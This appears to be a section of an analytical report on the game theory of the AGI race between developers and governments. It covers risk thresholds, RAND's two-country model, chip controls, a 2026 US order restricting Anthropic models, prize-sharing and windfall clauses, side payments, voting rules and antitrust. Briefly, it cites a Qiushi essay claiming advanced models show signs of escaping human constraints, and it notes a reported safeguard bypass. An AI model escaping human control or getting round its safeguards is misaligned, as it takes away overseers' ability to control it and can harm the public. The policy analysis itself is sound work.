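Two governments can agree on p and still have different thresholds because one expects to lose more from defeat. Suppose each would gain 10 (G) from a risky step that succeeded and lose 100 (L) in a catastrophe. If a government holds back, there is a 30% chance that its rival pulls ahead by safe methods and can then dictate terms. The expected loss from holding back, k, is 30% of what the government would lose if defeated. The threshold is (G + k) / (G + L), as it was for companies with bills to pay.

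| Loss from defeat | Expected cost of holding back (k) | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 3 | 11.8% |
| 60 | 18 | 25.5% |
| 200 | 60 | 63.6% |

At an agreed risk of 15%, a government that counts defeat as a loss of 10 refrains, while one that counts it as 60 proceeds. They already agree about the danger, so better evidence about it would not resolve their disagreement over whether to proceed, but better evidence about the rival might. If the second government thought its rival had only a 5% chance of pulling ahead, its threshold would fall to 11.8%, the same as the first government's.

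### The RAND model of two countries

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two countries, such as the United States and China, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. In the model, exactly one of them will build AGI, so restraint means careful development rather than a pause.

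The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B, from using the technology later. (Here B is not society's total gain.) If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country is first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the added danger. The expected payoffs are

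Both careful: 0.5A + 0.5B

Accelerating alone: (1 − x)A + xB − c

Careful while the other accelerates: xA + (1 − x)B − c

Both accelerate: 0.5A + 0.5B − c

Joint restraint is stable if neither country would do better by accelerating alone. Comparing the first two lines gives

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Abraham and colleagues summarise this condition as the risks outweighing the advantage of being first. It is weaker than their summary makes it sound, because c only has to exceed what a country expects to gain by speeding up, which is always less than half the gap between first and second place. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the gap is 80, but c only has to exceed 24. If each country would lose 400 in a catastrophe, restraint is stable at any agreed risk above 6%.

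| Payoff to each country | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerating alone | 74 | 44 |
| Careful while the other accelerates | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

When the cost c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, regardless of what the other does, which is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When c is 40, each prefers to stay careful if the other does. But joint acceleration is also stable, because once one country accelerates, both bear the cost whether or not the other accelerates too.

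A country's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be careful. In this model, being careful is better when that probability is above (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c. This threshold is 60% (24/40) when c = 40 but only 10% when c = 240. Verification, which Abraham and colleagues recommend, is thus most valuable when the danger is only moderately larger than the temptation.

The report also models a race of many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Countries can then stay careful even in the prisoner's dilemma if careful development earns more per round. With c = 10, a country gains 14 by accelerating alone. To outweigh that gain, careful development has to earn about 1.6 more per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 14 more if the chance is 50%. Profits from safer products may therefore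 support restraint for years but no longer be enough when AGI seems close.

### When only one country meets the condition

Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same payoffs and leave unequal ones to future work, but their formulas can also be applied when one country fears second place more than the other. Suppose both agree on a 10% risk of a catastrophe that would lower each country's payoff by 400, so the expected loss is c = 40. The first country still values second place at 20, while the second expects its rival to dominate it and values second place at −80. For the second country, accelerating alone is worth an extra 0.3 × 180 = 54. This is more than 40, so the second country fails the condition that the first country meets.

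| Outcome | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 | 10 |
| Only the first accelerates | 44 | −84 |
| Only the second accelerates | −4 | 24 |
| Both accelerate | 20 | −30 |

The second country accelerates regardless of what its rival does. The first would otherwise have stayed careful, but it can predict this and gets 20 by accelerating too, compared with −4 by staying careful. Both end up 40 worse off than if both had been careful. Inspections alone would not help, because they would only confirm that the second country was accelerating. To be deterred, the second country would have to expect a penalty of more than 14 for accelerating.

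Making second place less frightening would also work. If the second country valued second place at −30 instead of −80, its temptation would fall to 39 and it would meet the condition. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take a similar approach. They argue that the United States endangers itself by racing all-out in the belief that the winner will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their alternative, which borrows from the Cold War, relies partly on making the systems around AI more resilient. In the model's terms, a country that can withstand a rival's breakthrough has a higher B.

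The claim that a country must race if its rival does depends on a debatable assumption. In the RAND model, both countries suffer the full harm, c, if either accelerates, even if the careful one builds AGI first. If the danger came only from an accelerated system that won the race, a country would reduce that danger by staying careful. With the first country's payoffs, joint restraint would then require c to be above 30, and above 120 that country would stay careful even if its rival raced.

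Roussel and colleagues reach that last result in their own model, so they disagree with the view that racing is always the best reply. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about their paper, quotes a typical version of that view, that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, also finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a competitive model could create conditions for cooperation.

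### The fear of setting fire to the sky

The atomic bomb is the usual precedent for a government accepting a risk to the whole world because it feared a rival. The part of that story about Arthur Compton and his limit of three chances in a million needs some correction.

The figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, after interviewing Compton. Buck also quoted Compton as saying that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of the interview took place. The remark about slavery is in the memoir, so it is good evidence of how Compton later remembered the choice. The figure is not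 in the memoir, where Compton instead says the bombs must never be made unless calculations firmly rule out the danger.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, rejected the figure. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his 1976 letter: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Edward Teller had raised the possibility that a bomb might start a chain reaction in the nitrogen of the air, and Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues concluded that burning air would always lose energy faster than it gained it. But they still considered further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

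If genuine, the limit of three in a million would imply extraordinary caution, because it treats the end of life as about 330,000 times as bad as giving up the bomb, even with a possible Nazi victory included. The physicists stopped to check for a catastrophe during a war they feared losing, and they went ahead because they thought the danger was practically zero. The case therefore does not show a government knowingly risking the world.

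In a memoir published in 1970, Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and getting no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star. Some readers take this to mean that fear of ignition restrained Germany.

Historians give other reasons. According to Mark Walker, German army officials judged in the winter of 1941–42 that nuclear research could not affect the outcome of the war, and handed it to a civilian agency. Speer then gave it strong support, which he would probably not have done if he had thought it might burn up the planet. Heisenberg helped win that support by arguing that Germany had to continue because the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

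The Americans were making the same argument about Germany. *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (Reed, 2025), a review of Walker's book, describes autumn 1941 to mid-1942 as a turning point for both programmes, when Germany gave the bomb a lower priority and the United States began to spend heavily on it. Walker argues that the German project mattered less for what it achieved than for the fear it caused. In the RAND model's terms, the American government was almost certain that its rival was accelerating, but was largely wrong.

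### Money, chips and stated aims

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended that the US try to acquire AGI first through a programme like the Manhattan Project. No government has announced anything on that scale. The next table compares official commitments and aims, mostly from 2024 and 2025.

| Country | Public money and ownership | Advanced chips | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
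| United States | $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel; defence contracts worth up to $200 million each for four AI developers | Designs most of them and licenses exports | "Global dominance" in AI |
| China | State funds of 344 billion yuan for chips and 60 billion yuan for AI | Limited by US controls; building its own | AI agents and smart devices in over 90% use by 2030 |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | State-backed AI companies; Emirati shares in several US developers | US permission for up to 35,000 top chips each for two companies | For the Emirates, a leading AI nation by 2031 |
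| Britain | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit | Buys from US companies | To be "an AI maker, not an AI taker" |
| France | A state bank's stake in the developer Mistral; €109 billion of mostly private investment announced | Buys from US companies | Less dependence on the United States and China |

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) openly aims for dominance, a position only one country can hold. The Chinese State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" guidelines aim mostly for widespread use of AI, although China has also long aimed to lead the world by 2030. Abraham and colleagues note evidence that the United States concentrates on building frontier models and China on spreading them through the economy. If so, second place may be worth more to China than to the United States, which would give China less reason to accelerate. But published aims are weak evidence of what a government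 would do in a crisis.

Chip controls affect Chinese developers' capabilities more than their motives. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies had rented such chips overseas without importing them. *The Business Times* reported that Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these overseas chips.

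A slower rival lets American companies wait longer, because they have less reason to fear that it will go first. But the controls may also convince Chinese leaders that the United States means to keep them permanently behind, which would increase their fear of defeat. In the two-government example, raising the loss in defeat from 10 to 60 more than doubled the risk a government would accept. The controls reduce the danger only if the capability China loses matters more than the fear they add.

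The Gulf states have different stakes. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. An investor in all three cares less about which of them wins, so its relative stake is small, but it gains if they all proceed. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia also need American permission to get their chips. They can speed up the race by paying for data centres, but they would struggle to do anything the US government opposed.

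Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, is the only one of the few leading AI developers based in Britain or France. The two countries would receive a small share of the winner's profits but be fully exposed to a global catastrophe. This should make them cautious about the race but powerless to stop it, like the reluctant teams in the free-driver experiment. Their main reason to fund domestic developers is fear of losing access to other countries' systems, and an American order in June 2026 made that fear more reasonable.

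### Governments that hold developers back

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch off both models for all its customers to comply.

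The order took the form of a private letter telling Anthropic that it needed an export licence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly. The order was also a sharp change of policy, because in May 2025 the same department had announced that it would scrap the previous administration's AI export rule as a burden on innovation.

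Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company said the evidence it had heard concerned a narrow technique for finding software flaws, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government did not publish its reasons. Later in June, the government allowed some trusted partners to use the models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that it lifted the restrictions on 30 June and had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

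This is strong evidence that a government can stop a release within hours, even one that already has hundreds of millions of users. It is weaker evidence that the government was worried about a shared catastrophe, because the order restricted foreigners' access and left Anthropic free to keep training. A government that cared only about keeping its lead over other countries might have done the same.

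Such orders make developers more careful only to the extent that developers expect them more often after dangerous releases than after safe ones. Suppose an order lowers a company's payoff by 20. If the company expects one after half of its dangerous releases and a tenth of its safe ones, orders lower its average payoff by 8 more for a dangerous release than for a safe one. If it expects an order half the time in either case, it has less reason to release anything but no extra reason to be careful. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a legal process based on technical facts.

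China's government has also begun to talk more about restraint. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

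The essay was addressed to the party's own officials as well as to foreigners, which makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders have never considered the risk. However, it isn't binding, and a country that is behind has a reason to talk up the danger, since a general slowdown would help it catch up. In the RAND model, both countries hold back only if each believes the potential harm is great and knows that the other believes it too, and public statements are an easy way to start building that shared belief.

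Britain has gone furthest in proposing common rules. In a 30 November statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal fits Britain's interests, because Britain would lose less from a slower race than the leading countries would. Its willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence that those countries would sign too.

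### Where companies and governments want different things

A government that wants its country to lead in AI doesn't need any particular company to lead. If Anthropic paused alone, OpenAI and Google could keep the United States ahead, so the government would lose little while Anthropic lost customers. If all the American companies paused together, each would worry less about losing ground to the others, but the government would worry about China. A company may therefore prefer a joint national pause to pausing alone, while its government may prefer that the company pause alone.

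Foreign sales cause another conflict, because a developer earns money from customers abroad, some of whom a government may see as future rivals or as people who could misuse the system. The order of June 2026, issued to prevent a danger that Anthropic considered minor, cost the company revenue at home as well. Other governments could reasonably conclude that they need their own developers, so an order meant to contain one model could eventually lead more companies to take risks.

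Companies and governments can also disagree about how to use a system. In February 2026, the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company that keeps such limits loses contracts. If a rival accepts the government's terms, the government gets much the same capability from a developer with fewer objections.

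State support can hide these conflicts for a while, since a company that wants subsidies has an incentive to present its own success as the nation's. But a government has to look after the survivors of any disaster, while the company's owners can lose only what they invested. A well-informed government might therefore be more cautious than its developers about a failure that would damage the power grid or the banks. It might also be less cautious about a step that promised a decisive military lead.

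## Sharing the gains or moving the decision

As long as any developer can act alone, a remedy makes a difference only if it affects the developer most eager to proceed. Liability and deposits raise what that developer stands to lose. Other options are to reduce what it gains by going first, pay it to wait, or give the decision to someone else.

### Splitting the prize

In Tan's model of two rivals, a developer prefers leading once the prize is above I / ((1 − 2S)(1 − p)), where S is the follower's share and I is the cost of deploying. The level best for both developers together is (I + 2pL) / (1 − p). The two match when 1 − 2S = I / (I + 2pL), so the share the follower needs is

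S = pL / (I + 2pL)

With I = 10, p = 20% and L = 1,000, this is 200/410, or about 49%.

| Follower's share of the prize | Prize needed to lead |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 |
| 10% | 15.6 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 40% | 62.5 |
| 48.8% | 512.5 (the level best for both developers together) |
| 50% | No prize is large enough |

Giving the follower a small share of the prize has little effect. A quarter share only doubles the prize a developer needs before it will lead, and most of the effect comes as the follower's share approaches half.

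With an equal split, a developer has no reason to fear coming second. It will still proceed if the step is worth taking on its own merits, which in this example requires a prize of 525. It would receive half of the gain and bear half of the two developers' combined harm. An equal split also works no matter how bad the catastrophe would be, whereas the share in the formula rises from 40% when L is 100 to 49.9% when L is 10,000. Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, because a delay only postpones the benefits.

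The formula also applies to larger groups. With five developers, each of the four followers needs 19.8% of the prize, which leaves the leader with 20.8%.

However, some of a winner's gains are hard to share. Suppose half of a prize of 100 is money and the other half is power or prestige that stays with the winner. If the developers split the money equally, the leader gets 75 and the follower gets 25. At a 20% risk, going first is still worth 0.8 × 50 = 40, four times the cost of deploying, so both developers would still rush.

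Sharing the prize also protects only the people whose losses the developers take into account. Two companies that split everything would behave like one company, which might still accept far more risk than society would.

### Pledging the windfall to charity

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate a significant part of any profits too large to earn without a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough. The money would go toward benefiting humanity broadly, and especially toward reducing any harm from the AI that generated the profits.

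Tan treats this clause as a way of sharing the prize, but a donation to charity does not go to the losing developer. It reduces what the leader keeps without giving the follower anything the leader does not also get. In Tan's model, the leader would therefore have to donate about 98% of the prize to have the same effect as giving the follower 49%. This is true even if both developers care about the charities, as long as they value the donations equally whoever makes them.

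*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which teams give up safety for speed. In its main example, two firms compete, and each values the other's success half as much as its own. Without a clause, the paper's formulas give a 23% risk of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.58 for each firm, where 1 is the value of winning safely. If both firms pledge the whole prize, the same causes get the money whoever wins, so neither firm has a reason to give up safety for speed, and the risk falls to zero.

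The firms would sign only if they cared enough about those causes. A firm that valued the donations at 70% of the prize would sign, because it would expect 0.70 with the clause, more than the 0.58 it could expect from the race. A firm that valued them at 50% would expect only 0.50 with the clause, so it would refuse.

Firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five firms, the risk without a clause is 45% and each firm's expected payoff is only 0.33. Each would then sign even if it valued the donations less than a rival's victory.

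A firm might still prefer to stay out while the others signed. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined. This removes the advantage of staying out but gives each firm a veto. In their model all the firms have the same preferences, but among real developers the one that most wants to win may care least about the donations. If it valued them at 20% of the prize, it would refuse in both examples, and nobody's pledge would take effect.

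A firm might also regret its pledge once it found itself ahead. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would have no incentive to leave mid-race, but their own payoffs suggest that a leader often would. In the two-firm example, if both firms value the donations at 70% and have pledged everything, a leader that knew its position would do better without the clause in about 68% of races. Usually it would be far enough ahead to work safely anyway, so leaving would cost the charities money without adding danger. In about 12% of races, leaving would also bring back some risk of disaster. O'Keefe and colleagues also worried that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal attempts to collect the money.

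The clause does less to restrain a developer that has no rival. If that developer values the donations as much as its own spending, the clause does not change its threshold.

### Owning part of a rival

Companies that own shares in one another already share some of the gains. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports the stakes in Anthropic that Amazon and Google expected to hold after Anthropic's share sale and a private placement. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic and owns about 27% of OpenAI. The chipmaker Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

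Suppose Google and Anthropic are the two rivals in Tan's model and the winner takes everything. If Anthropic wins, Google gets 13.7% of the prize through its shares. This raises the prize Google needs before it will lead from 12.5 to 14.5. A 27% stake would raise it to 17.1. Either figure is far below the 512.5 that would be best for both developers. Anthropic has no matching stake in Google, so the prize it needs stays at 12.5. Shareholdings alone would close the gap only if each company owned about 49% of the other.

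The stakes also give their owners a reason to want more progress. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic holding in the first quarter of 2026, of which $12.3 billion came from revaluing the holding after a funding round. The holding may make Amazon worry less about losing customers to Anthropic, but Amazon would lose money if Anthropic paused and this alarmed investors. Cloud companies also benefit from Anthropic's sales because they keep a fee on those made through their online marketplaces, which brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year.

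Nvidia has even less reason to want a pause. Its shareholdings in AI developers may make it care less about which one wins, but it sells chips to all of them and profits when they train larger models.

Shareholdings can restrain a race only if they affect the people who decide. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes, according to Anthropic's prospectus, so Anthropic's founders and trust can ignore the two companies' wishes. Google's stake could still influence Alphabet's decisions, because Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet and own shares in it, so they would benefit personally if Anthropic succeeded. But Alphabet would receive less than a seventh of Anthropic's gains, compared with all of the gains from its own system.

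### A promise to stop and help

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to success and to help it instead. Keeping that promise would take a competitor out of the race. The charter suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and left the details to separate agreements.

Such a promise could have a large effect. In Tan's example with a prize of 100, a developer's threshold falls from 87.5% to 7.3% if its only rival drops out. If the risk were 20%, that developer would then wait, and both developers would be better off than if they had raced.

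The effect is much smaller if other rivals have made no promise. If three rivals each have an independent 50% chance of proceeding and one drops out, the chance that at least one proceeds falls only from 87.5% to 75%. The developer in the example would still lead, because it does so whenever that chance is above 72%.

The promise is also hardest to keep when it matters most. A developer that believes it is the safest will rarely agree that a rival qualifies. OpenAI was a nonprofit without shareholders when it wrote the charter, but its staff and investors now own shares that could lose much of their value if it stopped competing. Its foundation can choose directors who would honour the promise, but the crisis of November 2023 showed how quickly staff can defeat a board. Offering staff and investors shares in the project they were asked to help would make the promise easier to keep, since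 they would still receive part of the gains.

### Paying the keenest developer to wait

Those who would lose from a dangerous step could also pay the developer not to take it. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can often settle such conflicts privately if bargaining is easy.

Suppose three developers would each lose 100 in a catastrophe and would gain 5, 10 and 40 from success. At a 15% risk of catastrophe, only the third wants to proceed, and it expects to be 19 better off. If the other two gained nothing from its success, each would expect to lose 15, or 30 together. Any payment between 19 and 30 to the third for waiting could therefore leave all three better off. If the other two paid 12 each, the third would receive 24 instead of an expected 19, and each of the others would be 3 better off than if the third had proceeded.

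The developer gives up the payment if it proceeds, so its threshold falls from 28.6% to

(40 − 24) / (40 + 100) = 11.4%

Unlike a ban, the bargain stops the step only when the others expect to lose more from it than the developer expects to gain. At a 5% risk, the third developer expects to gain 33 and the others expect to lose a total of 10, so they could not offer the developer enough to stop.

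Neither of the other two could make the deal alone at a 15% risk, because each would save only 15 and the third wants at least 19. Each would also like the other to pay more. The same problem would be far worse among the billions of people a catastrophe could harm.

Payments can also encourage threats. The second developer would not take the step at a 15% risk, because it would expect to lose 6.5. But if it saw the third collect 24, it might announce a similar project and ask for money to cancel it. A company might even build a dangerous capability mainly to be paid for not using it.

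Hidden stakes can prevent a bargain that everyone would accept. Suppose the other two do not know whether the third developer would gain 40 or 50, and think the two equally likely. It would want at least 19 if its gain is 40 and at least 27.5 if its gain is 50, so it would accept an offer of 28 in either case. It would refuse an offer of 20 half the time, leaving the other two with the expected loss of 30, so that offer would cost them (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 on average. Since this is less than 28, they would sensibly offer 20. If the third developer's gain was 50, it would refuse and proceed, although a payment of 28 would have suited everyone.

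New entrants increase the payments needed. If a fourth developer also expected to gain 40 and could take the step alone, the first two would have to pay each of the keen developers at least 19, or 38 in total, which is more than the 30 they would save. Even if they could afford it, they would have to keep paying as other companies caught up.

### An experiment with side payments

Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, tested side payments in the laboratory game that had earlier shown strong free driving. They recruited 192 more students and compared their results with those from 72 students in the original experiment. Each team of two again wanted a group total of 2, 6 or 10 units.

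In the groups of six teams, cutting the total from 10 to the best level of 6 would cost each of the two keenest teams 32 tokens, so compensating them both would take at least 64. Each of the other four teams would gain 40 tokens, so no single team could profitably pay that much, but any two could do so together.

Under one set of rules, any team could offer another between 1 and 150 tokens to produce a particular amount. Under the other, only the teams that wanted less could make offers, and they had to choose between 34 and 70 tokens and between totals of 2 and 6. The two keenest teams then had to comply, and they split the money equally. All offers were binding.

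| Result per round, groups of six | Best outcome | No payments | Open offers | Restricted offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average group total | 6 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Group earnings, as a share of the best possible | 100% | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| Rounds with at least one payment | n/a | n/a | 68% | 28% |

Open offers made no clear difference to the total. Restricted offers reduced it significantly, but closed less than half the gap between free driving and the best outcome.

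The teams made at least one offer of payment in 97% of rounds with open offers and 87% of rounds with restricted ones. With open offers, however, they often failed to coordinate. In more than a third of the rounds where the two keenest teams received at least two offers between them, all the offers went to the same team, so the other had no reason to cut its production.

In the games between two teams, bargaining also failed because many open offers were too poor for the keener team. Most offers would have benefited the team that made them, but only 28% of open offers would have left the keener team at least as well off as free driving, compared with 79% of restricted offers. Even when an open offer would have benefited both sides, the keener team accepted it only 43% of the time, compared with 81% for restricted offers. Ghidoni and colleagues attribute the better results under the restricted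 rules mainly to the smaller choice of offers, and they found little sign that players were confused.

The result is discouraging because the experiment removed most of the obstacles that AI developers would face. Everyone knew what the others wanted, nobody could break an agreement and no new teams could enter. But the teams could not talk to one another, whereas companies could negotiate for months. In some earlier experiments, payments led to efficient results, and Ghidoni and colleagues note that their findings resemble those of studies without free communication. The exact figures are also uncertain, because there were only six to ten groups under each set of rules.

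### Letting a vote decide

A binding vote would take the decision away from the developer most eager to proceed. Weitzman proposes such a vote for geoengineering. Under his proposal, if too much cooling is three times as harmful as too little, increasing the cooling should require support from at least three-quarters of voters, while a quarter should be enough to reduce it.

The reason for three-quarters is that each person who already has enough cooling loses three times as much from a small increase as each person who wants more would gain. If F is the fraction who already have enough, an increase does more good than harm only when

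1 − F > 3F

which means that F must be below one quarter. More than three-quarters of people must therefore want the increase.

In the earlier example, three nations of equal size prefer levels of 2, 6 and 10. All of them would vote to raise the level to 2. Only two-thirds would vote to go further, so the level would stay at 2, which is best for the three together.

A similar rule could limit how much risk AI developers may take. With the five developers whose thresholds are 2%, 4.8%, 9.1%, 16.7% and 33.3%, a three-quarters rule would require four to approve a higher limit, so they would settle on 4.8%. A simple majority would choose 9.1%, society's threshold in that example. A supermajority rule can therefore be too cautious, and its result depends on who has a vote. Weitzman would give countries votes in proportion to population, which would include people who have no stake in an AI company.

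Weitzman also chose the three-to-one ratio somewhat arbitrarily, and suggests that a more cautious person might prefer a four-fifths majority and a less cautious person two-thirds. The rule might also miss the best level for AI if some people thought delay was as bad as haste, for instance because they were ill and hoped for a cure.

The actor most eager to proceed has an obvious reason to refuse such a vote. Weitzman admits he has no good answer to why a country would give up its freedom to act, except the hope that the danger will seem serious enough. Binding international votes also have few precedents.

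Countries might agree more easily before they know which of them will be the keenest. With the losses from the earlier example, a citizen equally likely to belong to any of the three nations would expect to lose 3 under free driving but only 1 under the vote, so everyone would sign. Once each nation knows its preference, a citizen of the keenest nation loses 2 by signing, while citizens of the other two gain 6 and 2. The others would still gain enough to compensate the keenest nation, but the agreement would then need a side payment as well as a vote. AI developers already have a fair idea of who is ahead, so they have lost some of the opportunity to agree in advance.

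A vote on a single limit doesn't have to settle how much each country will pay, whereas an agreement to cut carbon emissions does. Weitzman thinks this might make free driving slightly easier to control than free riding. His plan also includes an executive that could penalise countries for breaking the rules. Without such penalties, the keenest actor could vote and then ignore the result.

### When cooperation may be illegal

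Several of these remedies resemble the agreements between competitors that American antitrust law was designed to prevent. Paying a rival to postpone a model is like a drug company paying a competitor to delay a cheaper medicine, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 can violate antitrust law. Sharing profits with a rival can also be illegal, because it weakens both companies' reasons to compete. A windfall clause that left each company free to set its own prices and pace would probably be easier to defend.

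The problem became more urgent in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

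Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several leading companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The staff wanted governments to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI research. The plaintiffs see the statement as evidence that coordination had already begun.

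The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down by itself. But Mowshowitz, judging by Anthropic's prospectus, expects the company to slow down only if others do too. If the court accepted the plaintiffs' argument, companies could still slow down alone, which competition discourages most, but the law would forbid the joint slowdown that they are most willing to consider.

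The complaint may fail, because publicly agreeing with a proposal is different from making a deal to carry it out. If the companies had made such a deal, though, a safety motive would not necessarily protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the court did not accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

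Such laws also exist for a good reason. If companies all agreed to wait, they could save the billions of dollars it costs to train new models while still charging for their existing products. They could also use a safety agreement to exclude smaller rivals. An outsider would find it hard to tell such a cartel from a sincere pause, and the companies might have both motives.

Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work. A waiver would let developers compare evidence and plan a joint pause, but those most eager to proceed could still refuse to join.

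A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid both problems, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a private deal, and the developers most eager to proceed could not opt out. The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask for such a law or for an antitrust exemption. President Trump, however, rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".
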